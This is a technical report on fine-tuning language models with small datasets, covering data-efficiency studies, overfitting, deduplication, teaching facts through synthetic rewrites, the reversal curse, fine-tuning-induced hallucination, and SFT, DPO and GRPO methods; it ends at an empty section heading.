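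In the widest survey, *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, with 50 to 5,000 examples of each. Some tasks improved with just 50 examples. Others hardly improved until the training set passed a certain size, and then improved sharply. Most had levelled off by 2,500 to 5,000 examples. Accuracy before training did not predict how many examples a task would need, so a firm cannot estimate how much data it needs from the general model's test results.

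Je and Raffel estimate how much data a task needs from only 32 labelled examples, chosen from those the model is least sure about. They calculate the gradient for each example. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning from one example also helps with the others, so a small dataset should be enough. This similarity had a correlation of 0.675 with the speed at which tasks improved. They use it to estimate a curve, x^p, for the share of the possible gain that a dataset delivers, where x is the dataset's size on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for 5,000 examples. A task with p = 0.25 gets 90% of its possible gain from about 270 examples, while a task with p = 1 needs about 2,100. The correlation is only strong enough for a rough estimate, but a firm planning to label a few hundred examples could use it to check whether the task is likely to need thousands.

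### Broad behaviour

In 2023, developers commonly fine-tuned chat models on tens of thousands of examples or more. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used only 1,000, about 750,000 tokens in all, to fine-tune LLaMA with 65 billion weights. Most of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 itself. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. They also preferred its answers to those of a copy of LLaMA that the team had trained on the 52,000 machine-written examples in Alpaca.

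"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared training sets by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on several sets of 2,000 examples and having ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange data for quality raised the grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also produced better answers than wikiHow's, which all begin with "how to". Using up to 16 times as many examples from the filtered Stack Exchange data made no difference.

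But a thousand examples were not enough for behaviours that few or none of them covered. With no conversations in its training data, LIMA stopped following the instructions within three exchanges in six out of ten test chats. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Only 13 examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA answered safely in six of ten cases where the user had malicious intent. Each kind of behaviour seems to need its own examples, so a product that has to handle everything its users ask would need a larger set.

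However, nobody has shown that broad behaviour needs tens of thousands of examples, which is only the number developers tend to use. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* notes that many published studies train on more than 30,000 examples, which a single hospital could not collect. It managed with fewer than 5,000 on a handful of clinical tasks.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a broad skill keeps improving with more data. The team trained a model with 35 billion weights to answer questions from long documents it had never seen, such as court opinions and game manuals. Its score on a benchmark of 1,899 such tasks rose from 13.7% to 22.8% after training on 9,625 examples. Training on smaller subsets, starting at 100 examples, gave lower scores, and performance was still improving at the full set.

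The same team tested the effect of data quality. A large model, the teacher, answered every training question twice, once with the document and once without it. The team kept a question only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the grading criteria, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the gap was at least 40 percentage points. About a third of the questions failed. A model trained on 3,000 questions that passed scored 19.17%, against 17.75% for one trained on 3,000 unfiltered questions. The difference is 27 tasks and could easily be chance. The choice of teacher mattered more, moving the score between 19.7% and 22.8%, and the teacher that scored highest itself produced the lowest-scoring model. A firm that plans to train on a large model's answers should therefore try two or three teachers on a small batch before paying for the whole set.

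### A body of knowledge

Continued pretraining uses plain text, so the amount of data is usually measured in tokens. Gururangan and colleagues used 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens for each field. ChipNeMo, Nvidia's family of models for chip design, used 23.1 billion, according to *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025). At the lower end, *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) tried 50 to 400 million tokens of company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Loss on new filings fell so slowly that the curve looked almost flat. The paper takes this as a sign that finance is an efficient field to learn, but the curve could also be flat because the starting model had already learned most of what it could from such filings. Loss on filings also doesn't measure whether a model can answer questions about them.

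Many firms do not have enough text to reach even the low end. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is equivalent to 45,000 contracts of 5,000 words each. A firm with a few thousand contracts will usually do better to put them in a retrieval system.

The amount of data needed also depends on how good the starting model is. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on complete games but excluded replies to check from the loss, so the models were not directly trained to escape it. When they restored those moves to the loss, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5% counting the steps taken to restart training. The further a model had progressed on everything else, the fewer tokens it needed. A 7-billion-weight model that had seen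 very little of the programming language Rust caught up in a similar way.

The saving was specific to skills that the rest of the data supported. Marosi and Antal scrambled the labels of the chess moves to create an arbitrary rule that was as hard to learn from scratch as the real one. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule. By analogy, a strong general model should learn another state's tenancy law quickly because it resembles the law it was trained on. A firm's account codes are more like the scrambled rule, so a better starting model will help less with those.

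### How fast the gains shrink

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a formula to the loss after fine-tuning models of 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation:

loss = A ÷ (X^α × D^β) + E

D is the number of examples and X is another factor, such as model size. E is the loss that remains however much data there is, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as D and X grow. In most cases, a larger model helped more than a longer pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues recommended LoRA for thousands of examples and training all the weights for millions, though the number of examples at which training all the weights became better varied greatly between tasks.

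Newer measurements show how much β can vary. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten, and varied both the number of examples and the size of the model on two of them. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss on held-out data by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task, whether the model had 4, 8 or 14 billion weights. If E were zero, those cuts would make β about 0.20 and 0.08. Halving the loss by adding data would then take 30 times as many examples for leasing and more than 9,000 times as many for security, so any further money for the security task would be better spent on something other than data. The datasets were unusually clean, because a model had revised every example until it passed the customer's own test, so ordinary office records may give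 smaller returns.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when its loss keeps falling on the training data but starts to rise on held-out data. If a model is being fine-tuned on leases, an early update that lowers the loss on one lease usually lowers it on others too. After several passes over the same leases, most of the remaining errors involve details specific to one document, such as a tenant's name or an odd phrase, and further updates mainly teach the model to reproduce those details.

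In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 examples, held-out loss was lowest after about two passes through the data. By the eighth pass, it had risen by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. In every comparison, training once on 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than training twice on 5,000, by 16% on average.

A rising held-out loss does not always mean worse answers, though. On the customers' own tests, the model did at least as well after eight passes as after two, although its general ability to follow instructions had declined. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's answers also improved while its held-out loss rose, and they chose which version to keep by reading each one's answers to 50 prompts. A firm should likewise save the model after each pass and test every saved version on its expert questions.

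DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that specialist data does more good if training starts on it earlier. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned them on one of three specialist sets of about 300 million tokens each. In fine-tuning, held-out loss began to rise after roughly five passes. They then tried mixing the specialist set into pretraining as a small share of the tokens, and fine-tuning on it afterwards as before. With a 5% share, the number of passes during pretraining is

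0.05 × 200 billion ÷ 300 million ≈ 33

A model that had made 33 passes over music data in pretraining overfitted less when later fine-tuned on that data than a model seeing it for the first time. This is probably because 95% of the tokens in pretraining were general text, which kept the weights from fitting the quirks of individual documents. The first model also started with a lower loss, so it needed less fine-tuning.

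| Specialist set | Cut in held-out loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The cuts in loss look tiny, but they came with gains of up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music theory test. The best share depended on the length of pretraining. A 10% share worked best below 30 billion tokens, and 2% worked best beyond 240 billion, because the passes add up. The researchers model this by splitting the held-out loss into two parts:

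held-out loss = training loss + gap

As pretraining goes on, the training loss falls and the gap between it and the held-out loss widens. The held-out loss is lowest when the gap begins to widen faster than the training loss falls. This happens earlier when specialist text makes up a larger share of the training data.

Few firms could follow this advice. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* describes the companies that pretrain their own models as a smaller group among those that specialise. The experiment also leaves out fine-tuning a strong open model, the option most firms have. Its general models, including the one with 3 billion weights, were pretrained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas developers now use many trillions. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that a model pretrained on that much general data would need less specialist data to catch up.

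The researchers estimate that making the smaller model costs more than fine-tuning the larger one, but that its lower running costs make up the difference after about a trillion tokens of use. At 2,000 tokens per task, an insurer that sorts 50,000 documents a day would take 27 years to use that many, and a law firm with 1,000 queries a day would take almost 1,400. The estimate also assumes that the small model is good enough to replace the large one. It was good enough on proofs, but in chemistry it closed less than a quarter of the gap.

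Small datasets also cause problems. When the researchers cut the music set to 30 million or 3 million tokens, mixing it in from the start of a long pretraining run helped less and sometimes made the result worse. Introducing it near the end worked better with 30 million tokens but still led to overfitting with 3 million.

DatologyAI sells data curation to companies that train models, and its summary of the paper ends with an invitation to book a call. The advice to mix specialist data into pretraining therefore suits its business, though this is no reason to doubt the measurements. A firm that only fine-tunes can still use the finding about passes by making few of them over a small dataset. Mixing in some general text also helps, as a 10% share did in the same experiments.

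### Plotting a learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's test score against the amount of training data, and a firm can draw one from data it already has. It sets aside a test set, then trains the same starting model with the same settings on 10%, 30% and 100% of the rest. Each subset should contain the smaller ones, so that any change in score comes from adding examples rather than swapping them. Each step roughly triples the data, so the three points are about evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The chart should also show the scores of the starting model with the experts' prompt and of a simple classifier, which takes minutes to train.

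In an invented example, a clinic's model scores 70%, 78% and 82% as its training set roughly triples at each step, up to 1,000 labelled letters. The gain halved from 8 points to 4, so the next tripling might add 2. That would take about 2,300 more letters, or 115 hours of work at three minutes each. If the clinic receives 20,000 letters a year, 2 points means 400 fewer mistakes a year. At ten minutes per mistake, the time saved would exceed the time spent labelling in under two years. The clinic should decide what gain would justify the work before it sees the scores, because it is easy to find a reason to continue afterwards.

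Real curves are less regular. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, trained two small models to sort one person's emails by type and tested them on 135 emails. The simple classifier was a logistic regression based on the words and letter sequences in each email. The scores are percentages of emails sorted correctly, averaged over two runs.

| Labelled emails | Logistic regression | Model with 0.8 billion weights | Model with 4 billion weights |
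|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1 | 49.3 | – |
| 100 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 73.3 | 77.8 | – |
| 400 | 75.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| 587 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 76.7 |

The smaller model seems to stop improving at around 300 to 400 emails and then get worse. But a single email is worth 0.74 points here, and the test is too small to support that reading. The 95% margin of error on a score p from n questions is roughly

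1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error for a score of 73.3% on 135 emails is about 7.5 points either way, which is larger than any difference between the systems with 100 or more labels. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 1,900 test emails. Comparing two models on the same emails takes fewer, because only the emails on which they disagree affect the comparison.

Lucca set a target in advance: a fine-tuned model had to beat the logistic regression by 3 points at both 400 and 587 labels. The larger model led by 2.6 and 3.3 points, so it narrowly missed the target at 400. On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needed a reply, the logistic regression beat both fine-tuned models at every training-set size, and it answered in under a millisecond while the larger model took 1.7 seconds. The fine-tuned models' clearest advantage was on rare types of email,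 which the logistic regression never identified, but this advantage was inconsistent. The training set had only seven offers and eight spam messages, and Lucca suggests having at least 15 of each type before trying again. A firm in this position should label more of the rare types rather than more emails of every type.

A learning curve can also level off at a poor score. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a model learning to extract the points on which texts conflict had an F1 of only 48 after training on a quarter of the data, and the rest added little. A firm in this position should check whether its experts agree on the labels, and try a stronger starting model, before it buys more examples.

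### Removing duplicates and test questions

Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. If the same standard lease appears 40 times in a clinic's files, the model trains on it 40 times in each pass and may overfit to it while still learning from the other files. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) found that repeating facts too often during pretraining made models retain them less well, an effect it calls memory collapse.

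Exact copies are easy to find. A program strips out differences in spacing and capitals, computes a short fingerprint of each document and deletes any whose fingerprint it has already seen. For near-copies, it can list every run of five consecutive words in two documents and divide the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two letters with 200 distinct runs each, 160 of them shared, have 240 distinct runs in total and score 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67. The firm chooses a cut-off score by reading some pairs that score close to a proposed one. Leases need care, because two that share nearly all their wording may differ in the one clause that matters.

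Copies do the most damage when one is in the training data and the other is in the test, because the model can then score well by remembering. Splitting the files at random does not reliably prevent this. An email reply often quotes the message before it, so Lucca kept each conversation entirely in either the training data or the test. A clinic should likewise keep all the papers from one client's case together. It should then delete any training passage that shares a long run of words with a test question or its reference answer. When the test is about facts, matching words will miss paraphrases. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* went further and removed every paragraph that contained a tested fact, then added facts back in controlled amounts.

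The people who write the test questions should also work separately from those who write the training examples. Zhou and colleagues split their team into two groups for this purpose, but report that the groups had talked a good deal beforehand and ended up with some of the same ideas.

A firm cannot remove anything from its starting model's pretraining data, but it can check whether the test answers leaked into that data. The AllSpark Team did this by asking the test questions without the documents they depend on. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory, then scored almost zero once the team changed the names and numbers in the standard. Questions drawn from private files or recent events are the safest, and a firm's own records usually supply both.

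## Teaching new facts by further training on domain text

If a firm continued pretraining a model on its clean files as they stand, the loss would fall, and after enough passes the model could recite whole pages. But it might still get simple questions about their contents wrong. Researchers have largely worked out why through experiments since 2023. The remedy that has worked best is to have a model rewrite each document many times in different forms, then train on the rewritten text.

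### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people so that no other text would contain facts about them. Each had a six-sentence biography that gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, in that order. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies until it predicted nearly every detail correctly, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?". When tested with the same questions about the other half, whose biographies it had also memorised, the model answered only 9.7% correctly, and more than half of its correct answers were birth dates. A model over five times as large also failed.

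This happens because of how training measures error. By the time the model reaches the employer in a biography, it has read the person's name, birth date, city, university and subject. Any of these can help predict the employer, and the loss is equally low whichever ones the model uses. To find out which it used, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to guess the employer from the network's internal state at successive points in the text. The classifier was right about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. In effect, the model had stored "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", and a question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply the other details.

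When the same facts about a person are told in different words and in a different order, the person's name becomes the only reliable clue to those facts. The table shows how accuracy changed for the second half of the people.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but a different order | 70% |
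| Five, with different wording and order | 96.6% |

The timing of the questions also mattered. When the training text included questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. A firm should therefore mix questions and answers into its continued pretraining instead of saving them all for a later stage.

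These were tiny models trained only on biographies. A modern starting model has already seen varied text about millions of people, which probably helps, since in the same experiments varied biographies of some people also raised accuracy on people who had only one biography. But it does not remove the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a later study that confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights.

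### Facts learned in one direction

Training on many wordings of a fact does not teach a model to recall it in both directions if every wording puts the two halves in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". They gave each fact in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who matched a description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. Including other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn to reverse them, did not help.

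*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" strengthens the prediction of B after A, but not the prediction of A after B, which the reverse question requires. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained in one direction does not favor the right answer over wrong ones on the reverse question.

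Some training methods avoid this problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on each text twice, once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several such methods and found that they worked only when the model had to predict the name at some point in training. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. For a firm, the simplest solution is to state each important fact in both directions in the training text.

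Larger models have the same weakness. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models had stored nearly all the facts it tested, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. Letting the models reason first cut the failure rate to 11–12%. The models had particular trouble with rare facts and reversed questions. But a model can easily reverse a fact given in its prompt, which is one advantage of retrieval.

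### How new facts can damage old ones

Teaching a model facts through supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers can make it less accurate about things it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

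To establish what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and 36% of the facts fell into this class. They divided the rest into three grades by how reliably the model answered. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested each fine-tuned model on questions outside its training set. The table gives the percentage of those questions answered correctly.

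| Facts in the training set | At the best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the model's most likely answer sometimes got right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Only unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them and they had done little harm. Accuracy fell as it memorised the rest. Across all the mixtures, each tenth of the training set that consisted of newly memorised facts lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. On the facts the model had known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes on unknown facts alone. Accuracy also fell, though less, on types of question absent from the training set.

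Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". This model answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and its accuracy held up after 50 passes through the training data. None of these methods helps a firm that wants to teach the model new facts.

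Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B and found the same effect, so it is not limited to PaLM. With 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on other previously known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall when they trained on the known facts alone.

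They also tested why. Gekhman and colleagues had thought that the model was learning a habit of giving answers it had no basis for. If so, any new facts should do the same damage. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, cost 10.3 points on real places, while random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" cost 2.1. With a million new facts, the realistic names cost 39 points and the codes no more than 4. Their explanation is that a network represents similar names in similar ways, so the update that places Bergadena in Greece also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece:

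change in an old answer ≈ learning rate × push towards the new answer × similarity of the two names

By this account, a firm's internal product codes should be fairly safe to teach, but new towns, drugs or statutes are riskier if their names resemble ones the model has already learned.

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points with a method called self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after one pass on known facts, then continued training on everything with an added penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

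loss = next-token loss + λ × difference from the saved copy's predictions

With λ set to 1, the model learned the new facts almost as well as in ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA barely reduced the damage in the same test. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where new facts were only incidental, self-distillation cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. All these tests used small models and short answers, so a firm would still have to check its own model for damage.

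### Rewriting documents before training

Most firms have far too little text for ordinary continued pretraining. Thomson Reuters had 200 billion tokens for its legal model, while a housing code might have 100,000. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, showed that a model can expand a small collection into one large enough to learn from. Their method, EntiGraph, used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of synthetic text.

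The first step is to split documents into passages short enough for a model to rewrite without skipping anything. Each passage should keep its title, section number and date, because if the generated text says only "this section", the model can't recall the facts when asked about that document. Allen-Zhu and Li found that replacing "she" with the person's full name made facts easier to extract. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), adding the name of the source website to the start of each training text increased how much a model could store.

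A second model then writes new texts from each passage. EntiGraph first asks the model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then asks it to explain how two or three of them are related according to that document. This yields a lot of varied text, since a document with 30 such entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. EntiGraph works on one document at a time, while *EmbGen* (2026) groups related passages from across the collection and writes questions from them. *EmbGen*'s advantage over other methods grew as the collection became more varied.

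Active Reading, developed at Meta, lets the model choose how to study each document (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*). The model first proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline for a historical period, and then carries out each one. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simpler successor, uses seven fixed prompts for every passage: key concepts, a mind map, implications, questions that require reasoning, a case study, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's explanation.

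The generated texts are then used for continued pretraining, ideally alongside the original documents. Some general text is always mixed in as a precaution, which is known as replay. Lin and colleagues made general text 10% of the mix for small collections and 50% for very large ones. If the starting model has only been pretrained, as in EntiGraph, it still needs supervised fine-tuning afterwards.

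### One sentence in six forms

Suppose a housing code says, "Section 14. A landlord must give a tenant at least 60 days' written notice before ending a monthly tenancy." Training on this sentence alone mainly teaches the model to complete it. The table gives six other forms of the sentence, each with a question that training on that form should help the model answer.

| Form | Training text | Question |
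|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "If you rent by the month, your landlord has to tell you in writing at least 60 days before ending the tenancy." | How much warning should I get? |
| Reversed statement | "The rule that requires 60 days' written notice to end a monthly tenancy is section 14." | Which section sets the notice period? |
| Question and answer | "Can a landlord end a monthly tenancy by phone? No. Section 14 requires written notice." | My landlord told me on the doorstep. Does that count? |
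| Link to another rule | "Section 22 lets a tenant challenge a notice shorter than the 60 days in section 14." | What can I do if I got only 40 days? |
| Worked case | "A landlord gives written notice on 1 March. The tenancy cannot end before 30 April." | My notice is dated 10 June. When could I have to leave? |
| Contrast with the old rule | "The notice period was 30 days until the amendment. It is now 60." | Isn't it 30 days? |

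A model would write each form in dozens of wordings. It would also need to see section 22 to write the link, and the old law to write the contrast. Nobody has tested this exact set, but the SPA experiments suggest that variety helps. With the same number of training tokens, using any one of SPA's seven prompts alone gave between 79.0% and 85.5% correct answers, and using all seven together gave 87.7%.

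### What rewriting achieves

The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The models answered without seeing the documents, except in the last row. EntiGraph's questions had four options each, so guessing would score 25%.

| | EntiGraph | Active Reading | Active Reading | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Articles and short books | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Company filings | Short Wikipedia passages |
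| Starting model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Text generated | 455 million tokens | 4 billion words | 4 billion words | 120 million tokens |
| No further training | 39.5 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 31.3 |
| Original text only | Below 39.5 | 15.9 | 10.5 | – |
| Paraphrases only | – | 25.7 | 17.6 | 86.9 |
| Questions and answers only | – | 47.9 | 17.2 | 89.6 |
| The full method | 56.2 | 63.3 | 26.8 | 91.3 |
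| No training, documents in the prompt | 60.4 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 91.4 |

Training on the original text alone helped little, and in the EntiGraph experiment it made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the small collection pulled the model away from ordinary English and stated each fact in too few ways. Training on rewritten text helped in every case, and the gain rose steadily with the amount of text. EntiGraph gave the model about 80% of the improvement that a search system did.

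Simple paraphrases did much better in the SPA test than in the others, probably because the task was easier and the test used a very large amount of generated text. It had 4,000 generated tokens for each token of the source, which was only about 30,000 tokens long. The top scores in that test are too close to rank. SPA scored 91.3% and Active Reading 90.3% on 974 questions, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points on each score. SPA's practical advantage is its low cost. On EntiGraph's articles and books, it scored 57.0% with a text generator that cost about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

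The generator doesn't have to be stronger than the model that learns from its texts. In the Active Reading experiments, Llama 8B scored 66.3% after training on text it had written itself and 62.3% after training on text from the 70-billion-weight version. Variety in the generated text seems to matter more than the generator's strength. Tang and colleagues also tested SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train the generator. It did well with little text but levelled off at 74.2%, because its output had become repetitive.

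Changing the training procedure may reduce the need for generated text. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts some of the input tokens during training, which presumably stops the model from relying on their exact wording. On a set of questions about companies, it scored 26.8 using only the original documents. Standard training scored 22.4 with nine times as much text, made up of paraphrases, and 24.5 with five times as much text, generated by EntiGraph. Combining *KItCAT* with paraphrases raised its score further.

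### Where retrieval is still needed

Training on rewritten text is least reliable where specialist work needs precision. On company filings, Active Reading correctly answered 66.2% of the questions that only required finding information, against 84.7% for the model without this training but with the right documents in its prompt. Tang and colleagues did not test fields that demand heavy numerical reasoning. Wrong answers can also be plausible. When Lin and colleagues asked one of their models who had won a particular award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year and was named in the same document. A legal model that confused neighbouring section numbers in this way would produce citations that look genuine.

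Recall also falls as the collection grows. Lin and colleagues found that adding 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set sharply reduced accuracy on the original ones. They recovered most of the loss by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in far more general text. They then trained WikiExpert, an 8-billion-weight model, on a trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia, plus an equal amount of general text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than that of a Llama model 50 times its size. But a model trained with Active Reading on only the relevant articles scored 63.3% on the Wikipedia part of the test.

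Models probably have enough room for new facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, so one with 7 billion weights could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The difficulty is getting the model to learn the facts and recall them later.

Rewriting also makes it harder to keep up with changes in the law. If a legislature raised the notice period in section 14 to 90 days, the old figure would still be in hundreds of generated texts, including worked cases and links to other sections. The firm should record which source passage each text came from, so it can find and replace the outdated ones before training again.

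Generated text can also introduce errors. EntiGraph and SPA both give the generator the source passage, and SPA's prompts tell it to keep strictly to that passage, but the generator can still drop an exception or miscount a deadline. At 350 generated tokens per original token, a housing code of 100,000 tokens becomes 35 million, which would take one person about 1,750 hours to read. A program can compare the numbers and section references in each text with its source, though it would also flag a correct date in a worked case if that date is not in the source. Experts can read a random sample. If they find no errors in 300 texts, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of 70,000 texts is still 700. If the generator misreads a sentence, the error can also appear in every rewording of it, which makes the trained model more likely to learn it.

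In the EntiGraph experiment, the search system placed the right article among its top results for 99.6% of questions. Even so, with retrieval, the trained model scored 62.6% and the untrained one 60.4%. This gain of about 2 points is small, like MedGemma's lead from medical training in *MedMeta* when both models had the right documents. A better starting model made a bigger difference, with GPT-4 scoring 86.1% when given the full article in its prompt.

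The case for training is stronger when a question draws on documents that a search would not bring together. After instruction training, the EntiGraph model could compare one journalist's articles on American dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*, although no generated training text had covered both. Lin and colleagues add that a trained model needs no search index and can work with shorter prompts, which makes each answer faster and cheaper. If an answer has to cite its source, the firm still needs retrieval, because the weights don't record which document a fact came from.

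## Teaching expert judgement from labelled examples and graded answers

A firm can teach a model facts by training it on rewritten versions of its documents, but much of its experts' judgement is recorded only in their decisions. Examples include which letters a clinic's lawyers marked urgent, which of two drafts a partner sent out and which claims the firm settled. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement fine-tuning can all use these records, but they reward different things and so fail in different ways.

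### What each method rewards

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the expert's answer, but the model may copy the wrong things from it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from a startup that sells model-training tools, cites evidence that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up its style and confidence but not its accuracy. Likewise, a legal clinic that trains a model on its best lawyer's letters may get one that writes "the claim is plainly out of time" without counting the days. Errors can also build up in long answers, because in training the model always continues from an expert's text. If it makes an early mistake in its own letter, it has to continue from a passage unlike any it trained on.

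Direct preference optimisation (DPO) suits experts who can compare two drafts faster than they can write their own. Its loss, −ln σ(β × [gap now − gap in the starting model]), depends only on the gap between the two drafts' log-probabilities. Suppose the better answer starts at a log-probability of −40 and the worse at −45, and training moves them to −60 and −95. The gap widens from 5 to 35, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, but the better answer is now about 500 million times less likely than before. The lost probability has moved to other answers, which no expert has compared. A firm can catch this by tracking the probability of the preferred answers as well as the loss.

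In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the update reinforces those that beat the group's average. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, give the formula for a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

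The update raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose a clinic's lawyers would settle a dispute over a 300-dollar deposit, and two of the model's eight answers recommend settling. Those two score 1 and the rest 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two right answers an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Later in training, when seven of eight are right, the one wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

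Here the grader is a program that compares the model's recommendation with the lawyers' label. The lawyers don't have to explain their decision, because the model writes its own reasoning and training reinforces whatever reasoning led to the right label. Reinforcement fine-tuning also tends to cause less forgetting, because the model trains on answers it was already likely to produce. But an answer can earn a high score without being right.

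Training on graded answers mostly makes existing skills more reliable. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with supervised training on the model's own correct answers. GRPO scored 77.8%, 10.9 points higher than supervised training, but it did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve at all. If a legal clinic's model never recommends settling, the lawyers would need to write some example answers or start from a better model.

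### Bridgewater's document filter

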